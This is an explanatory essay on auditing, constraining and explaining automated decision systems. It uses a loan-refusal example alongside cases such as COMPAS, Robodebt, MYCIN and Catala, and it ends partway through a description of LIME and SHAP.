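# Auditability and explainability of AI systems and how they support governance

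## What auditing, constraining and explaining an AI system require

Organisations use AI systems to make or inform decisions about credit, welfare, housing, immigration and jobs. Governing such a system involves auditing it (checking what it did), constraining it (limiting what it can do) and explaining it (saying why it made its decisions). How hard this is depends partly on how the system is built and partly on what records its makers keep. Auditing has the longest history of the three. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Academic work on auditing algorithms has grown mainly since 2014.

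A bank's software might refuse a loan to an applicant who has a missed payment on record, debts at 30% of income and one year in their current job.

The applicant wants to know which of these facts counted, whether the bank had them right, and what would have to change before applying again. The bank wants to know whether the software still follows its lending policy and whether the people it turns away would have failed to repay, which is hard to check because they never got the loan. A regulator cares less about one file than about patterns across thousands. It wants to know whether the bank refuses one ethnic group more often than another with similar finances, and whether anyone at the bank is responsible for noticing. A court has to decide whether this refusal broke the law and who is liable, so it needs evidence of what the software did when it made the decision, which the current version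 may not reproduce.

No single document serves every audience. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses Mark Bovens's model of accountability, in which an actor gives an account to a forum that can impose consequences. Courts, regulators, professional peers, elected politicians and the public are all forums, and information that suits one can be useless to another. Sending everything to everyone makes the problem worse. An applicant who receives the bank's full technical file is probably no better informed than one who receives nothing.

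### The terms, and how they come apart

| Term | Meaning | In the loan case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit | A systematic, evidence-based check of a system or organisation against a stated standard | An examiner compares a year of refusals with discrimination law |
| Auditability | The degree to which a system and its makers produce and keep the evidence an audit needs | The bank has stored every application, score and outcome |
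| Transparency | The availability of information about a system's design, data and use | The bank publishes the factors its software takes into account |
| Explainability | The degree to which people can get understandable reasons for a system's outputs | The applicant learns that the missed payment tipped the decision |
| Traceability | The ability to link an output to the version, settings, data, design choices and people that produced it | The bank can name the version that ran and the manager who approved it |
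| Accountability | A relationship in which someone must answer for the system to a body that can impose consequences | A court orders the bank to reconsider |

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability so that a system can have it without being transparent or explainable, although people often treat the three properties as the same. The paper's own cases show how much these properties can differ.

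COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and it gives no reasons for its scores. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what later happened. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The developer disputed the charge of bias. The journalists had audited the program with very little transparency and no explanations. Verma and colleagues still class the case as a failure of auditability, which seems fair because a defendant could not check or contest the basis of an individual score, even though outsiders could measure the overall pattern.

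Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, chose which student grants to verify with a simple rule based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. An official could have explained any selection in one sentence, but that explanation would not have shown that the rule fell hardest on students with a non-European migration background. Outside auditors established this after the agency gave them data and documents. Explainability did not protect the students, and auditability did not help them until somebody carried out an audit. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

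Transparency without explainability is also common. After users noticed in 2020 that Twitter's automatic photo cropping tended to favour white faces, the company published the code and ran a contest for outsiders to find biases in it. Independent researchers and the company's own team confirmed the problem. They could test the code, but they could not tell from the code alone why the software had picked one face over another.

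Traceability is easiest to see in a system's records. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, suggests logging the system's version and each modification to it, including who made the change, on what authority and why. A bank with such logs might be able to rerun the refused application and get the same refusal every time without knowing why the software refuses it. A bank can also have a sound explanation for today's refusals but no record of which version produced last year's.

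Accountability sometimes comes without any of the other properties. Dutch authorities falsely accused over 20,000 families of fraud using a risk-scoring system for childcare benefits. Citizens did not know that an algorithm was scoring them. The government resigned over the affair in 2021, after the harm was done. The Alan Turing Institute's training course *Accountability in AI* splits accountability into answerability, meaning who has to justify a decision, and auditability, meaning how they show that the justification holds. In its example, a rejected job applicant suspects bias. The employer has to explain the result and also produce records, made at the time, of the steps it took against discrimination, so that the applicant doesn't have to rely on the employer's word.

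### Reviewability

Cobbe and colleagues propose reviewability as the central concept instead. A decision process is reviewable if its operators keep targeted records at every stage: commissioning, model building, decision-making and later investigation. They take the idea from English administrative law, which imposes no general duty to give reasons and has long had to deal with officials whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Judges ask whether the official considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones, got the facts right and avoided the appearance of bias. They mostly do not ask whether the decision itself was right.

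This has an advantage in the loan case. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, a perfect explanation of the software's calculation would still show that the missed payment led to the refusal. The error is in the payment record, which the software used without checking.

Errors can also come from the target that designers choose for a system. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a US health algorithm that researchers examined in 2019. It was meant to find patients who needed extra care, but its designers had it predict future costs. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients selected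 for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%. A record of the decision to predict costs would have indicated the source of the error.

Cobbe and colleagues go further and say that reviewers can check whether a decision rested on relevant factors without understanding how the model works. This is less convincing because, as they note, a learned model can use one fact as a proxy, or stand-in, for another. A list of approved inputs does not show whether a combination of them is acting as a proxy for ethnicity. Someone has to test the outputs or examine the model to find out. Verma and colleagues treat reviewability as part of auditability, as does the definition in the table.

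### Rules, networks and hybrids

A *symbolic system* follows explicit rules or logic that people can read. The bank might refuse anyone who has missed a payment in the past two years and has been in their current job for less than two years. Anyone with the rule and the applicant's file can work out the computer's answer by hand. Lenders' points-based scorecards are also symbolic systems. The rules can still be unfair or badly chosen, as DUO's were, and they are no longer easy to follow when a few thousand of them interact.

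The behaviour of a *neural system* depends on numerical weights learned from data. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In a lending system, for example, a unit might multiply the number of missed payments (1) by 0.8, the debt ratio (0.30) by 1.5 and the years in the job (1) by −0.2, for a total of 0.8 + 0.45 − 0.2 = 1.05. The unit passes on the total if it is above zero, and otherwise passes on zero. A network connects many such units in layers, each layer working on the outputs of the one before. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts with arbitrary ones, compares the network's predictions with what happened to past loans, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A person can easily understand what one unit does, but a network can have billions of weights, as the language models behind today's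 chatbots do, and there is usually no place in it where a person could look up the policy on missed payments.

A *hybrid system* combines neural and symbolic parts, both of which help to produce or check the output. A network might extract income, debts and missed payments from the applicant's bank statements, and written rules might then make the decision. Or the network might make the decision and the rules might block certain results. In both designs, the readable part only works on what it receives. If the network misreads a statement and extracts a missed payment that never happened, the system will apply the rules correctly to false information.

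Constraining a system requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Suppose the bank specifies that one missed payment must never be enough to refuse an application. In a small symbolic system, a reader can check whether the rules comply. With a neural network, the bank mostly has to test many applications and hope that the system treats untested ones the same way. In a hybrid system, the bank can add a rule after the network that sends any such refusal to a human. None of these methods helps with requirements that nobody can state precisely, such as "treat applicants fairly".

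### Where opacity comes from

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms, which Cobbe and colleagues apply to whole decision processes. The first is secrecy, as firms conceal data, models and procedures to protect commercial interests. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code or statistics. The third is the scale and form of learned models. Their mathematics does not match the way people reason, so even a specialist with full access may not understand them.

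Designers can completely remove only the last of these, and only by choosing a model small and simple enough to read. For large networks, researchers have tools that reduce the opacity but do not eliminate it. Better presentation partly addresses a lack of expertise, but a competent regulator or adviser will often help an applicant more than a clearer diagram. Cobbe and colleagues make a similar point when they object to making the people subject to models do the work of understanding them.

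Secrecy comes from incentives, contracts and law, so even a simple system can be secret. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it. Cobbe and colleagues think that record-keeping could substantially address secrecy. That looks optimistic, because records give a firm something to disclose but don't oblige it to disclose anything. Their case is stronger for unwitting opacity, a category they add themselves, because good record-keeping does fix the problem when nobody thought to write down why a bank bought a system or who chose its training data.

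### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output. Suppose the bank's letter says that it refused the loan because the applicant had been in their current job for only one year. Someone reruns the application with ten years in the job, and the software still refuses. They then restore the one year and delete the missed payment, and the software approves. The letter's explanation was plausible but not faithful, because job length made no difference to the outcome.

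The gap arises because many explanations are *post hoc*, meaning that a separate method calculates them after the model has decided, and that method can misdescribe how the model decided. Readers can't see the calculation, so they judge a reason by whether it sounds like something a lender would care about, and a false reason can pass that test as easily as a true one. A false reason may even pass more easily if the network has picked up an odd pattern, such as the hour at which people apply, because the true explanation would then sound like a mistake.

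Rerunning an application with one fact changed is a useful but inconclusive check. If either of two facts was enough on its own to cause a rejection, changing them one at a time still produces a rejection, so both look irrelevant.

### What audits examine, and who carries them out

Mökander separates technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's properties and outputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine the governance of the organisation behind it. A technology-oriented audit of the bank's lending software might submit pairs of applications that differ in only one characteristic. Social scientists have used this method on human decision-makers for decades. In one study that Mökander describes, researchers sent employers similar fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. A process-oriented audit would look at who approved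 the software, what tests they required, and how the bank handles complaints.

System audits and process audits can each miss problems that the other would find. Paired applications can reveal a disparity without showing where it came from or whether anyone at the bank knew. A process audit can find that every approval was in order even though the model discriminates. Verma and colleagues point out a practical advantage of system audits, which is that outsiders can often run them without the provider's permission. In the Gender Shades study, for instance, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis services from outside and found that IBM's misclassified the gender of dark-skinned women about 35% of the time, compared with 1% for light-skinned men.

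Either kind of audit can be internal or external. Internal auditors work for the organisation. They have access to code, training data and staff, and they can stop a faulty system before its release. But organisations seldom publish what their internal auditors find, and outsiders have little reason to trust the results. External auditors are more credible, but they usually have less access, and what they can establish depends heavily on it. Verma and colleagues describe external audit reports as objective, though their chapter also warns of firms that audit and advise the same client. Financial auditing combines internal and external audits in a model called three lines of defence, in which management, internal auditors and external auditors have complementary responsibilities.

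A more basic doubt is whether audits produce knowledge at all. In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power called financial auditing a ritual of verification whose main function is to produce comfort. Organisations build control systems and reports that an auditor can check, and the auditor then checks those. At the bank, this could mean a fairness policy, a committee that meets every quarter and signed minutes of each meeting. An auditor could confirm all of it without anyone having compared refusal rates between groups. Mökander is fairly positive about comfort, since regular and open procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests. But he also reports that safety audits can become box-ticking, which creates a false sense of security that can make accidents more likely.

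Power has since qualified the argument. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) holds that auditing is not inherently harmful, and that an audit trail can make visible a value, such as fairness, that would otherwise go unseen inside an organisation. He also describes how staff who know that their performance figures are crude come to treat them as facts anyway. Among AI audits, Power's critique applies most to process audits, where the evidence is largely paperwork that the organisation prepared for inspection. It applies less when an auditor submits a thousand paired applications and counts the refusals, provided that the bank does not choose the applications.

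## Rules and models that people can read directly

A rule engine is a program that applies a stored list of if-then rules to a set of facts. The simplest kind finds a rule whose conditions the facts meet, adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. An engine can also work backwards from a question, looking first for rules that could answer it and then for the facts those rules need. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose a treatment, worked this way. Most commercial rule engines later copied its method of explanation.

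### "Why" and "how" in MYCIN

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY instead of answering, the program displays Rule 037 and marks the conditions it has already established: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If it is also true that the patient caught the infection outside hospital, there is strong evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves up a level and shows that the program needs the family to identify the organism. HOW moves down a level and shows how the program established a condition. It cites Rule 027 for the point about oxygen and the doctor's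 answer to question 11 for the staining result.

These answers come from the history tree, which the engine builds as it runs. Each entry holds a goal, the question or rules the engine used to pursue it, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed. The program answers WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. It can also explain why it did not reach a conclusion. For example, Rule 009 points to the bacterium Neisseria if the organism is gram-negative and round. If the organism is rod-shaped, the rule fails, and the program can report that the shape condition was not met.

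The trace is a faithful explanation because it lists the rules that produced the answer. The English wording is also close to the code, because MYCIN's developers wrote every rule from a library of 60 building blocks and gave each block a template for translating it. However, programmers built the explanation routines on their own understanding of the interpreter, the part of the engine that decides which rule to try next. The routines did not read the interpreter's code, so a change to it could have made some explanations wrong without anyone noticing.

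A trace can accurately show which rules a system applied without justifying them. Clancey later tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach students and found that the explanations helped them surprisingly little. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he argues that the rules are based on knowledge about disease that they leave out. One of his examples is a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug discolours developing teeth, but the rule doesn't mention this. A doctor who reads the trace learns that the child's age ruled out the drug, but can't tell from it whether an exception would be sensible.

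### Law written as code

Tax and benefit systems are probably the most consequential rule engines in use, and many of them are very hard to read. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) studied the rules that calculate French income tax. The 2018 version had 92,000 lines in 48 files, written in a language that the tax administration had designed around 1990. The administration had published most of the rules, but not another 35,000 lines of code that controlled how they ran. The researchers took over a year to work out what the language meant. For instance, a box left blank on the tax form has the value "undefined", which behaves differently from zero. Programmers convert it to zero by writing "+ 0" after it, so a reader who assumes that "+ 0" has no effect will misread the rule.

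Catala is a programming language designed to prevent this. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) explains the language with Section 121 of the US tax code, which covers profits from selling a main home. The general rule exempts the profit if the seller owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000, and another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. A single seller with a profit of $300,000 therefore pays tax on $50,000, while a qualifying couple with the same profit pays no tax.

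Statutes usually put the general case first and the exceptions later. Most programming languages encourage programmers to put the exceptions first, which scatters the code for a single paragraph of the statute. In the language Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work together to write each piece of code directly beneath the paragraph it implements. They label the exceptions, and the compiler (the program that turns the code into something a computer can run) works out which one applies. The researchers also proved mathematically that the core steps of this translation are correct. The proof helps auditors because it links the code the lawyer reads to the code that runs.

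Some mistakes are easy to spot when a statute and its code appear side by side. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022), a set of slides, first sketches an exemption rule informally and tests whether the periods come to *more than* two years, although the statute on the same slide requires two years *or more*. Somebody with exactly two years would lose the exemption. The Catala version a few slides later gets this right, and readers can also see that it counts two years as 730 days, a choice the statute left open.

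The same slides describe coding the French housing benefit. The team turned 106 pages of law into 7,000 lines of code, which took 50 hours of paired work and another 120 hours of legal research and programming. They found errors in the law, including an executive order that gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47. The government corrected the amount in July 2022.

It is harder to show that such code gives people what the law entitles them to. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) finds that earlier projects mostly compared their code with the administration's software or with another calculator. If both contain the same misreading of the law, the comparison will not reveal it.

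Use is still limited. Université Paris-Saclay's *The "Catala" project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) lists two proofs of concept, one with the family benefits fund and one with the tax administration. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), most such work worldwide is at the pilot stage. Tax law suits this approach because it consists largely of calculations, as *Machina Pauliana* (2026) points out, and has fewer terms like "reasonable" that need judgement. That project applies Catala to Dutch insolvency law and uses a language model to supply the judgements, which makes it one of the hybrid systems discussed later. Catala's own handbook urges caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits.

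### The loan on a scorecard

Suppose the bank from the previous section uses a scorecard and approves anyone with at least 3 points.

| Condition | Points available | The applicant's points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No missed payment | 2 | 0 |
| Debts under 35% of income | 2 | 2 |
| At least two years in the job | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 |

The applicant has a missed payment, debts at 30% of income and one year in the job, so the bank refuses the loan.

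To audit the scorecard, an examiner recomputes the score for every stored application and compares the results with the bank's decisions. A mismatch means the bank used a different scorecard, someone overrode its result, or the stored data has changed since.

The bank explains the refusal by looking at where the applicant lost points. The applicant is one point short, so either a clean payment record or another year in the job would have been enough. Of these, the applicant can gain only the extra year in the job by waiting. The debts played no part in the refusal, because the most anyone can score with a missed payment and a short time in the job is 2.

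The card is also small enough to check completely. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible applicants, and the bank approves exactly those who meet at least two conditions. Time in the job therefore matters as much as each of the other two conditions, even though it earns half as many points, which few people would guess from reading the card. The check also shows that one missed payment is never enough to refuse an application, as the specification requires, because an applicant who meets the other two conditions scores 3 and is approved.

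The bank can also predict the effect of changing a rule. If it lowers the job requirement from two years to one, the change affects only people with between one and two years in the job who meet exactly one of the other conditions. All of them, including the applicant, move from refusal to approval, and the bank can list them by name before it makes the change.

### Readable models learned from data

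People chose the points on that card. A computer can also learn a readable model from past loans, if designers restrict the model's form.

An *additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds up the results: score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt ratio) + f₃(years in job). The curves can take any shape that fits the data, but each depends on only one input, so a person can plot them and read off exactly what each input contributed. Shapley values, covered in a later section, are an attempt at a similar breakdown for models without this form. A plain additive model cannot represent interactions, such as debt mattering more for people in new jobs. Designers can add curves for selected pairs of inputs, but this makes the model somewhat harder to read.

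Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, showed why it is useful to see the curves. Their additive model of deaths from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers could see the asthma term and remove or correct it. A neural network trained on the same data might well have learned the same pattern in a form they could not read directly.

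A *monotonicity constraint* forces the score to move in only one direction as an input rises, so that, for example, higher income never lowers it. Raw data often breaks such a rule by chance. Suppose the best-fitting contributions for three income bands are 1.0, 1.6 and 1.4. If the top two bands hold equal numbers of people, a constrained training method can give both 1.5, removing the dip. The constraint then holds for every possible applicant, which no amount of testing could establish for an unconstrained network.

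The guarantee that the bank's scorecard never penalises higher income holds only when everything else stays the same. Someone who moves to a better-paid job goes back to zero time in the job, so they could lose a point and be refused the loan as a result.

A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that matches a case determines the prediction. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, a program that finds the best possible list of a given kind and proves that it is optimal. The best list is the one that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.005, an extra rule must correct at least 0.5% of the cases to be worth including.

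There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS discards them in bulk. For example, the best list so far might have three rules and get 34% of cases wrong. With 0.005 added for each rule, its total is 0.355. If two opening rules already misclassify 35% of all cases, their total is 0.36. Later rules cannot undo those errors because the first match decides, so CORELS can drop every list that starts with those two rules. Once it has examined or ruled out every list, the best one found is provably optimal. This generally took about ten minutes on the researchers' datasets. The proof covers only the training data and candidate conditions the researchers supplied, so a different choice of age bands could produce a better list.

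### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known test of CORELS used data on COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the audit that produced the data. The journalists used a public records request to obtain two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They counted medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

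Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. It argued that a judge needs to know whether a given score means the same thing for everyone. ProPublica's own figures largely support Northpointe on this point. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides' figures can be right at once because the measures are linked by arithmetic:

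false positive rate = (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × share of reoffenders flagged

ProPublica's data had 1.06 reoffenders for every non-reoffender among Black defendants, and 0.65 among white defendants. Even if the other two terms had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. When the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, no tool can equalise all of these measures unless it makes no errors. Choosing between the measures means deciding what fairness requires, and publishing COMPAS's formula would not have settled that. The recorded rates are also open to question, because they count charges and so depend partly on whom the police arrest.

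*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept some reoffenders who fell outside its two-year window, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

CORELS produced a list of three rules from this data. The list predicts reoffending for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Lists like this were right 66.5% of the time on cases that were not used to build them, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Matching COMPAS is a modest achievement, since predicting that nobody will reoffend would have been right for 55% of the people in ProPublica's table.

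The lists did not use race, but they had much the same racial disparities as COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records (4.4 offences against 2.6). The source of the disparity is visible in the readable model. Anyone can also see that the list predicts reoffending for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age with three prior offences, and a defence lawyer could raise this with a judge.

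### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop CORELS, thinks results like this should change policy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. If an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, readers can't tell which cases those are.

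Rudin applies this to ProPublica, which also used a statistical model to estimate that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar ages and records. She objects that the model describes patterns in the scores and doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. That is a fair criticism of the model, but it doesn't affect the error rates, which ProPublica counted directly.

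Her other main claim is that opaque models are usually no more accurate than readable ones when the data consists of meaningful, structured facts such as age or debt. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by more than that. Models with many inputs also lead to more data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers to a 130-item questionnaire, about 73% of the completed questionnaires will contain an error. Simpler models reduce mistakes but don't eliminate them, as Angelino and colleagues mention that officials have also miscalculated a fully public risk score with only nine factors.

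Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would prohibit deploying a black box if a readable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well readable models do on the same task.

Companies can object that they can't charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy. She accepts this and suggests paying developers a lump sum. COMPAS is a good example of the problem she describes, since its documentation suggests that experts designed it and that people could read it if it were not a trade secret.

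Another objection is that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a well-designed model rewards real improvement, so applicants raise their scores by becoming better borrowers. This is too optimistic for most models in use. An applicant could use a loan from a relative to get under the bank's 35% debt limit for a day, and the bank would learn nothing useful about whether they will repay.

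More evidence on accuracy has appeared since she wrote, and the findings depend on the type of data. For tables of meaningful facts, they mostly support her. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But opaque models are improving too. Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, trained a neural network on millions of artificial tables, and it beat the previous leading methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. This suggests that opaque models could become more accurate than readable ones on such data, although the study mainly compared the network with other opaque methods and so didn't directly measure that difference.

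Small gaps in accuracy can also matter. If a bank decides 100,000 applications a year, one percentage point is 1,000 decisions. Rudin's stricter rule would let the bank keep its black box, because the models would not perform equally well. The weaker rule seems more useful here, since a regulator would at least learn what the bank gains from opacity.

The case for directly readable models is much weaker for images, sound and free text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so there is no useful scorecard for an X-ray. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. The resulting networks have readable parts, but nobody can work out their answers by hand.

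It is also unclear how well people understand the models that researchers call readable. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with neural networks. It found that rule sets and decision trees were still the most common form of explanation, but few of the studies had tested them on people.

### The limits of readability

The most obvious limit is size. Merigoux puts the software for various French family benefits at 6.9 million lines. Reading it once, at one line per second for eight hours a day with no days off, would take about eight months, and the law would probably change in that time. Nobody can check the whole system by reading it, but an engineer can trace a single case through it, which is one advantage over a neural network.

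Small models can also mislead. A decision tree checks a series of conditions, and people often treat the path that a case follows as the explanation. Suppose the bank turns its scorecard into a tree that checks debts first, then missed payments, then time in the job. The applicant's path is "debts under 35%, missed payment, less than two years in the job, refuse". The tree is correct, but the first condition is redundant, because the bank would have refused this applicant whatever their debts. An applicant who reads the path might pay off debts even though this would not change the decision. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) found redundant conditions of this kind in trees from a wide range of learning programs and gave a fast method for removing them.

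Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard it is to find good explanations for different kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means that no known method achieves this in every case.

| Question | Scorecard or other linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
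| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Are these facts enough to fix the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of facts that fixes the decision? | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |

To confirm that a missed payment and a short time in the job are enough to refuse the loan, the bank awards all the remaining points on the card and checks that the total is still below 3. This takes one sum, however many conditions the card has. A neural network's inputs can interact in any way, so the bank has to rule out approval under every combination of the other inputs. With 50 other yes-or-no inputs, there are about a million billion combinations.

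Finding the *shortest* explanation for a decision tree's output can be hard, which is surprising because people tend to think of trees as the most readable models. Removing redundant conditions until none are left is easy and usually good enough. The difficulty is a worst-case result and doesn't arise for a tree that fits on one page. It matters more for large trees, and for any law that would require the shortest possible explanation.

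### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a simple rule to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income benefit recipients had reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. The agency assessed benefits by the fortnight, but the tax office often held only a total for a longer period, such as a year. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips or bank records, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

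For example, someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system divided their annual income of A$26,000 by 26 to get an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. It then treated them as having earned that amount even in the fortnights when they had reported earning nothing, and calculated that they had to repay benefits.

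Anyone who knew the averaging rule could check the result with a calculator, but the method was unlawful because entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, which an average doesn't show. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawfully claimed debts at no less than A$1.7 billion, affecting about 433,000 people.

Several people with access to the rule recognised the problem. According to the royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023, government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but officials went ahead. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled against debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients had little chance of hearing about them. The government conceded the point only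 in November 2019, when a recipient, Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court.

The rule also passed an outside check in 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government agencies, tested the system's business rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the agency held. The system did calculate debts as its designers intended, but the audit applied the wrong standard because it did not resolve whether the law allowed that method of calculation.

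Recipients had the strongest reason to object but were badly placed to do so. Many did not know the agency had averaged their income, and they had to find payslips from years earlier to prove they owed nothing. A readable rule is of little use to people who have not seen it or can't afford to challenge it.

In a language like Catala, the division by 26 would have appeared directly beneath a provision about fortnightly income, where any lawyer reviewing the code would probably have noticed the mismatch. But lawyers had noticed it in 2014 anyway, so publishing the code and the law together would have made more difference. Tenants' groups, journalists and welfare lawyers could then have found the mismatch and taken it to court years earlier.

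## Explanations calculated after a model has decided

Anyone who saw Robodebt's averaging rule could check it with a calculator. Many models are too large to check by hand, so people usually rely on post hoc explanations. The three most discussed methods are LIME, which fits a simple model around one decision; SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs; and counterfactual explanation, which finds a change that would have reversed the outcome. All three can work by sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs, so they suit almost any model.

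Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a neural network that gives each application a refusal risk between 0 and 1. The applicant with a missed payment and a short time in the job gets 0.9, and the bank refuses the loan.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Their idea is that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain one output, the program takes four steps:

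1. It makes a few thousand variants of the input. For text it deletes random words, for an image it greys out random patches, and for a table it adds random noise to the numbers.
2. It runs the model on every variant and stores the outputs.
3. It gives each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original case and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, a variant at distance 1 counts for 0.37 and a variant at distance 2 for only 0.02.
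4. It fits a weighted linear model that may use only a few inputs, and reports that model's coefficients as the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how far g departs from the real model f on the variants, weighted by π, and Ω penalises complexity. For the refused applicant, the missed payment might add 0.4 to the predicted risk and short job tenure might add 0.2.

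The method depends on settings that have no obviously correct value, especially σ. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that no linear explanation will be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, although the program can measure and report how well its linear model fits. The units of explanation limit which reasons the method can show. If a model labels photographs as "retro" because they are sepia-toned, a list of important patches cannot express that reason.

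### SHAP

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the formula to model outputs and called the result SHAP. The players are the facts about the applicant, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output.

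Let v(S) be the model's average output when the facts in the set S are known and the remaining facts vary as they do in some reference population. With n facts in total, the share of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the average output when fact i becomes known. The first is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the facts in S come before i. A fact's share is therefore its average effect over every order in which someone could learn the facts.

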